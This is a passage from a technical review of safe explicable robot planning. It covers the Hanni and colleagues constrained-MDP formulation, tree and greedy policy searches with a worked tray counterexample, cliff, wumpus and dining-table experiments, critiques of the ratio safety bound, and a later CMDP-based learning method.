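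$$\max_\pi\ V_H^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_R^\pi(s) \ge \delta\, V_R^*(s) \ \text{ for every state } s$$

where $V_R^*(s)$ is the best value in the robot's model and the designer chooses $\delta$, which is above 0 and at most 1. The search covers only deterministic stationary policies. With $\delta = 1$, the robot must act optimally in its own model, and the person's expectations only break ties. Lower values of $\delta$ allow some slack, as in the relaxed priority orderings.

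Unlike a CMDP budget, the bound applies from every state, so the robot must also meet it in a rare storm.

The objective also covers every state, and usually no safe policy is best from all of them. Suppose a robot carries a tray through a kitchen and then a hall. In each room it can go straight through or take a detour the person expects. In the robot's model, the delivery is worth 100 and each detour subtracts 6. In the person's model, the delivery is worth 50, and a detour adds 20 in the kitchen and 10 in the hall. Neither model uses discounting.

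| Detours | Robot's model, from kitchen | Robot's model, from hall | Person's model, from kitchen | Person's model, from hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Kitchen only | 94 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Hall only | 94 | 94 | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 88 | 94 | 80 | 60 |

At $\delta = 0.9$, taking both detours is unsafe from the kitchen. Of the three safe policies, "kitchen only" is best if the robot starts in the kitchen, and "hall only" is best if it starts in the hall. Hanni and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if its value in the person's model is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one. Their Pareto set therefore contains both single-detour policies.

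The Pareto set here reflects only uncertainty about where the robot will start. If the robot is known to start in the kitchen with probability above one half, "kitchen only" is the better choice. Unlike the Pareto set in a multi-objective MDP, this one does not offer trade-offs between safety and explicability, because every policy in it has passed the same safety test. To see those trade-offs, a designer would have to solve the problem again for other values of $\delta$.

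### Removing actions that no safe policy uses

With 16 states and 4 actions there are $4^{16}$ deterministic stationary policies, more than 4 billion. Hanni and colleagues reduce this number by testing each action separately. Let $Q_R^*(s,a)$ be the value in the robot's model of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The method removes $a$ from state $s$ if

$$Q_R^*(s,a) < \delta\, V_R^*(s)$$

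This never discards a safe policy. Suppose that policy $\pi$ takes the removed action $a$ in state $s$. Acting optimally afterwards is at least as good as following $\pi$ afterwards, so

$$V_R^\pi(s) \le Q_R^*(s,a) < \delta\, V_R^*(s)$$

and $\pi$ breaks the bound from $s$. The stricter fractional rule attributed to Wray and colleagues lacks this guarantee.

A policy made up only of permitted actions can still be unsafe, because their losses can add up. Each detour with the tray keeps 94% of the best value if the robot then goes straight, so both pass the test, but taking both keeps only 88%. The planner therefore still has to search through combinations of the remaining actions.

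### Searching downwards from the best policy

The exact method is *policy descent tree search*. It runs as follows:

1. The planner starts with an optimal policy for the robot's model, which satisfies the bound.
2. It creates new policies by changing one action in one state, using only changes that do not raise the value in the robot's model.
3. It discards a new policy if that policy breaks the bound from any state. Otherwise it continues the search from there.
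4. Among the safe policies found, it keeps those that no other dominates in the person's model.

Step 3 relies on the policy improvement theorem, a standard result that Hanni and colleagues apply in reverse. If changing the policy's action in one state brings no improvement in that state, the new policy is no better from any state. Each policy further down a branch is therefore no better than the one above it, so the planner can drop the whole branch once a policy breaks the bound.

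The method can reach every safe policy from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ without passing through an unsafe one. Take any safe policy $\pi$ that differs from $\pi^*$ in several states. In at least one of these states, switching to the action of $\pi^*$ does not lower the value. If every such switch lowered the value, making all of them together would lower it too, and $\pi^*$ would be worse than $\pi$, which is impossible. The differences can therefore be undone one at a time, without ever lowering the value, until the policy is $\pi^*$. Reversing this path gives a descent from $\pi^*$ to $\pi$, and every policy on it is safe because it is at least as good as $\pi$ from every state.

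The argument concerns only the robot's model and applies to every safe policy, whether or not it is in the Pareto set. Completeness therefore takes a lot of computation, because the search visits every safe policy and there can be exponentially many.

*Policy ascent greedy search* is a faster method that returns one policy. It also starts from the robot's optimal policy, then goes through the states and actions, making each change that keeps the policy safe and does not lower its value in the person's model. It stops when a complete pass changes nothing.

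Hanni and colleagues state as a theorem that this policy belongs to the Pareto set. They argue in a proof sketch that if a better safe policy existed, some single change would still improve the current one. Such a change would exist, but it might be unsafe. Suppose the kitchen detour adds only 5 in the person's model and the hall detour adds 20. If the search tries the kitchen detour first, it accepts it, which raises the value in that model from 50 to 55. Adding the hall detour would then break the safety bound, and undoing the kitchen detour would lower the value. The search therefore stops with a value of 55 starting from the kitchen and 50 starting from the hall, although taking only the hall detour is safe and has a value of 70 from both.

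If the search had examined the hall first, it would have found the better policy. A planner could therefore run the search several times with different orders and compare the results. This would take little computation because the search evaluates so few policies.

For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues group states by hand-chosen features and require the same action throughout each group. Both searches then work on groups instead of states. The guarantees still hold if a sensible policy would take the same action in every state of a group. Otherwise, the grouping may exclude the best policies, and Hanni and colleagues leave the size of that loss for future work.

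### Simulations and a robot at a dining table

In two of the test problems, a robot walks past a cliff to a goal. In the robot's model, it can walk along the edge without slipping, but the person believes it might fall. The small version is a 4 by 5 grid with 16 non-terminal states. The large one is a 4 by 100 grid with 301 non-terminal states, which Hanni and colleagues grouped into 10 clusters.

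In the third problem, the robot collects gold coins in a 5-by-5 cave and tries to leave without meeting a monster called the wumpus. The reward is 30 for each coin, 100 for leaving and −100 for meeting the wumpus. The robot's moves are reliable, but the person believes they are partly random, which makes going near the wumpus seem more dangerous. The clusters reduce the 2,116 non-terminal states to 15.

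The table gives the number of policies each method evaluated, with running time in minutes in brackets. Hanni and colleagues used a laptop with a dual-core processor.

| Problem and bound $\delta$ | Tree search without removing actions | Tree search | Greedy search | Size of Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff, 1.00 | 8,448 (4.8) | 256 (0.3) | 9 (0.01) | 1 |
| Small cliff, 0.95 | 8,448 (4.8) | 2,816 (1.7) | 10 (0.01) | 1 |
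| Small cliff, 0.90 | 169,000 (102.2) | 149,000 (90.3) | 19 (0.01) | 3 |
| Large cliff, 1.00 | 368 (5.0) | 16 (0.5) | 5 (0.1) | 1 |
| Large cliff, 0.95 | 1,846 (21.0) | 1,677 (18.2) | 30 (0.4) | 3 |
| Large cliff, 0.90 | 2,268 (25.4) | 2,060 (25.0) | 27 (0.4) | 2 |
| Wumpus, 1.00 | 61 (0.9) | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.1) | 1 |
| Wumpus, 0.95 | 61 (0.9) | 13 (0.3) | 5 (0.1) | 1 |
| Wumpus, 0.90 | 24,000 (359.1) | 729 (42.1) | 5 (0.2) | 197 |

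Removing actions helps most when the bound is strict. At $\delta = 0.90$ it reduces the number of evaluations on the small cliff by only about 12%, but in the wumpus problem it cuts the time from almost six hours to 42 minutes. The order of the search matters more on the small cliff, where removing actions at $\delta = 0.90$ still leaves about $4^{15}$ policies, roughly a billion, and the tree search evaluates 149,000 of them.

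Even so, it took an hour and a half on a problem with 16 states, and 164 minutes at $\delta = 0.85$. Hanni and colleagues compared it only with brute-force searches through all policies, because they knew of no earlier method that handled both several models and a safety bound.

On the cliffs, the robot's best policy follows the edge, but the person expects it to stay as far away as possible. The safe explicable policies keep some distance from the edge without making the longest detour. In the cave, the robot's best policy collects both coins while staying close to the wumpus, but the person expects it to keep away and take only one. At $\delta = 0.90$, the tree search found 197 policies. Hanni and colleagues chose the one with the greatest average distance from the wumpus. That policy collects both coins by a longer route.

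The greedy search was also tested on a MOVO, a wheeled robot with arms, which fetched a napkin for a person at a dining table. The person expected the napkin beside her plate. A vase of water restricted the movement of the robot's arm, so the robot's best policy was to put the napkin next to the vase, farther from her. With $\delta = 0.85$, the robot drove around to her side and put the napkin beside the plate. With $\delta = 0.80$, it moved the vase out of the way first.

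Moving a vase of water might seem risky, and the bound allowed it only because the loss under the robot's model was small enough. The experiments also measure explicability by the value in an assumed model, not by asking observers. They therefore show that the algorithms find the intended policies, but not that people were less surprised.

### How far the assumptions hold

The method needs both models, but only an error in the robot's own model can lead the planner to accept a policy that violates the safety bound. The person's model does not appear in the constraint, so a wrong estimate of it makes the robot less explicable without weakening the bound.

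Requiring both models to share the same states is also a strong assumption. In the box example, the robot's state includes whether the cup is full, which the person may not know. Her model can ignore the water by treating full-cup and empty-cup states the same way, but it cannot describe how her opinion changes when she notices the water, because the formulation keeps her model fixed. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) lets the person's understanding of the robot change as she watches. After seeing the robot walk safely along a cliff edge several times, she might no longer expect it to make a detour.

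Hanni and colleagues also assume a rational observer, for whom a policy with a higher value in her model is more expected. But a policy can surprise her without having a low value. A robot that delivers the napkin and then spins around three times may lose almost no value in her model and still startle her. A high value also doesn't mean that she can tell what the robot will do next. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls behaviour explicable if it conforms to any one of the expected plans. *Predictable* behaviour must also leave few possible ways for the plan to continue. If two routes have the same value in her model, either is explicable, but she may not be able to guess which one the robot has started.

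The treatment of safety is the weakest part. The bound limits the loss of expected return, on the assumption that unsafe behaviour has a low return. Like a budget on expected cost, it does not distinguish a small certain loss from a rare disaster with the same average loss. The bound is also relative, so the robot's optimal policy always counts as safe, even if it has a 5% chance of injuring someone. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about returns and suggest that future work could consider how much behaviour varies. A separate damage cost with an absolute budget, as in a CMDP, would also help.

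The ratio causes a further problem when returns can be negative. If the best value from some state is −100 and $\delta$ is 0.9, every policy must reach at least −90 from there, which even the optimal policy cannot do. Adding a constant to all rewards in a discounted problem also changes which policies are safe, even though it leaves their ranking unchanged. If the constant raises every value by 900, a best value of 100 becomes 1,000, and the permitted loss rises from 10 to 100.

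A designer can avoid this by limiting the loss to a fixed amount $\sigma$ and requiring $V_R^\pi(s) \ge V_R^*(s) - \sigma$. The proof that removing actions is harmless and the descent argument both still work with this bound, because they only compare values. The designer would still need to choose $\sigma$. In one cliff problem, walking along the edge earns 94 and the longest safe detour earns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest $\delta \approx 90/94 \approx 0.957$.

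### Which part of the problem makes it hard

Hanni and colleagues present the second model as the main obstacle, since the objective and the constraint no longer share an occupancy measure. But the tray example is difficult even though its two models have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. If there are fifty rooms, each with its own cost and benefit for a detour, a robot that starts in the first room must choose the detours with the highest total benefit whose total cost is at most 10. This is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard.

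Randomisation removes this particular difficulty. If the robot may choose at random in each room, it should take the detours with the most benefit per unit of slack used first, and take the last one with the highest probability that the remaining slack allows. In the original example, it would always take the kitchen detour and take the hall detour with probability $2/3$. The value of this policy from the kitchen is exactly 90 in the robot's model. In the person's model, its value is 76.7 from the kitchen and 56.7 from the hall, both higher than for "kitchen only". Restricting the robot to deterministic policies therefore makes the problem harder and leaves some of the slack unused.

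There may still be good reasons for the restriction, since a robot that chooses its actions at random is unlikely to seem more understandable. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports another practical objection. Its CMDP solutions were usually randomised, and following them sometimes led to random walks that explored inefficiently. The remedy was to pick the safest of the actions that the randomised policy might take. In the hall, this would mean going straight, which gives "kitchen only" again.

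Requiring the bound to hold from every state adds a separate complication, because each starting state has its own occupancy measure and one stationary policy must produce them all. This creates the same kind of link between sets of unknowns as planning with two models does, even if both models have the same transition probabilities.

When the transition probabilities also differ, allowing randomised policies no longer makes the problem a linear program. The descent search is hardly affected, because it moves through policies using only the robot's model, and the second model adds just one more evaluation per policy. The second model's share of the running time is probably small, given the structure of the search, but the experiments do not isolate it because they include no version in which both models have the same dynamics.

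### Returning to a CMDP

A later method, *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025), avoids the second set of dynamics by measuring explicability differently. It applies to a robot that learns its policy by acting, and aims to limit danger both during and after learning. It builds on *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang), which measures explicability by comparing the runs that the robot produces with the runs that the person expects.

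The comparison uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $\pi_H$ and $P_H$ be the policy and the transition probabilities that the person expects, and let $P_R$ be the true transition probabilities. If both sides agree about the starting state, the negative of the divergence over a finite run is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_H(a_t|s_t)\,P_H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)\,P_R(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\right]$$

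where the expectation is over real runs of the robot's policy $\pi$. The person's beliefs now appear only inside the logarithm, as part of a score for each transition. Nobody has to simulate the robot in a world that works as the person imagines, so a single occupancy measure is enough.

Suppose the person thinks there is a 2% chance that the robot will step along the cliff edge, and a 10% chance that it will slip if it does. If the robot always takes this step and never slips, the step scores $\log(0.02 \times 0.9) \approx -4.0$. A safe step that she considered 95% likely scores about −0.05. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the unexpected choice rather than from her mistaken belief about slipping.

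(The term $-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)$ depends on the policy, so the score is not quite an ordinary reward. It gives the robot some credit for randomising, and many learning algorithms can handle a term of this kind.)

In practice, the person's policy and beliefs are unknown, so Gong and Zhang learn a substitute reward from people's feedback on the robot's behaviour. They tested the approach with simulated people on navigation tasks and ran a user study.

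*Safe Explicable Policy Search* maximises an explicability score of this kind under two constraints. One limits a safety cost, and the other limits how far the robot's performance on its own task may fall below its best possible level. Both constraints use the robot's model, so the problem is a CMDP. The method solves it by adapting *Constrained Policy Optimization*, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps while trying to keep each new policy within its budgets. Giving safety its own cost also corrects a fault of the earlier version, which counted slow but harmless behaviour as dangerous.

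Hanni, Montaño and Zhang tested the method in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot has to avoid hazards, and on a UR5 robot arm. They report that the method learned explicable behaviour that met the safety requirements and kept the desired level of performance. Unlike the tree search, the method does not need a list of states, so it can handle continuous movement.

In exchange, the designer gives up the exact guarantees. The policy is learned from sampled experience in small approximate steps, so it may exceed a budget during training or fall short of the best explicable policy. The method returns one policy instead of a Pareto set, and its limits apply only on average from the starting distribution, not from every state.
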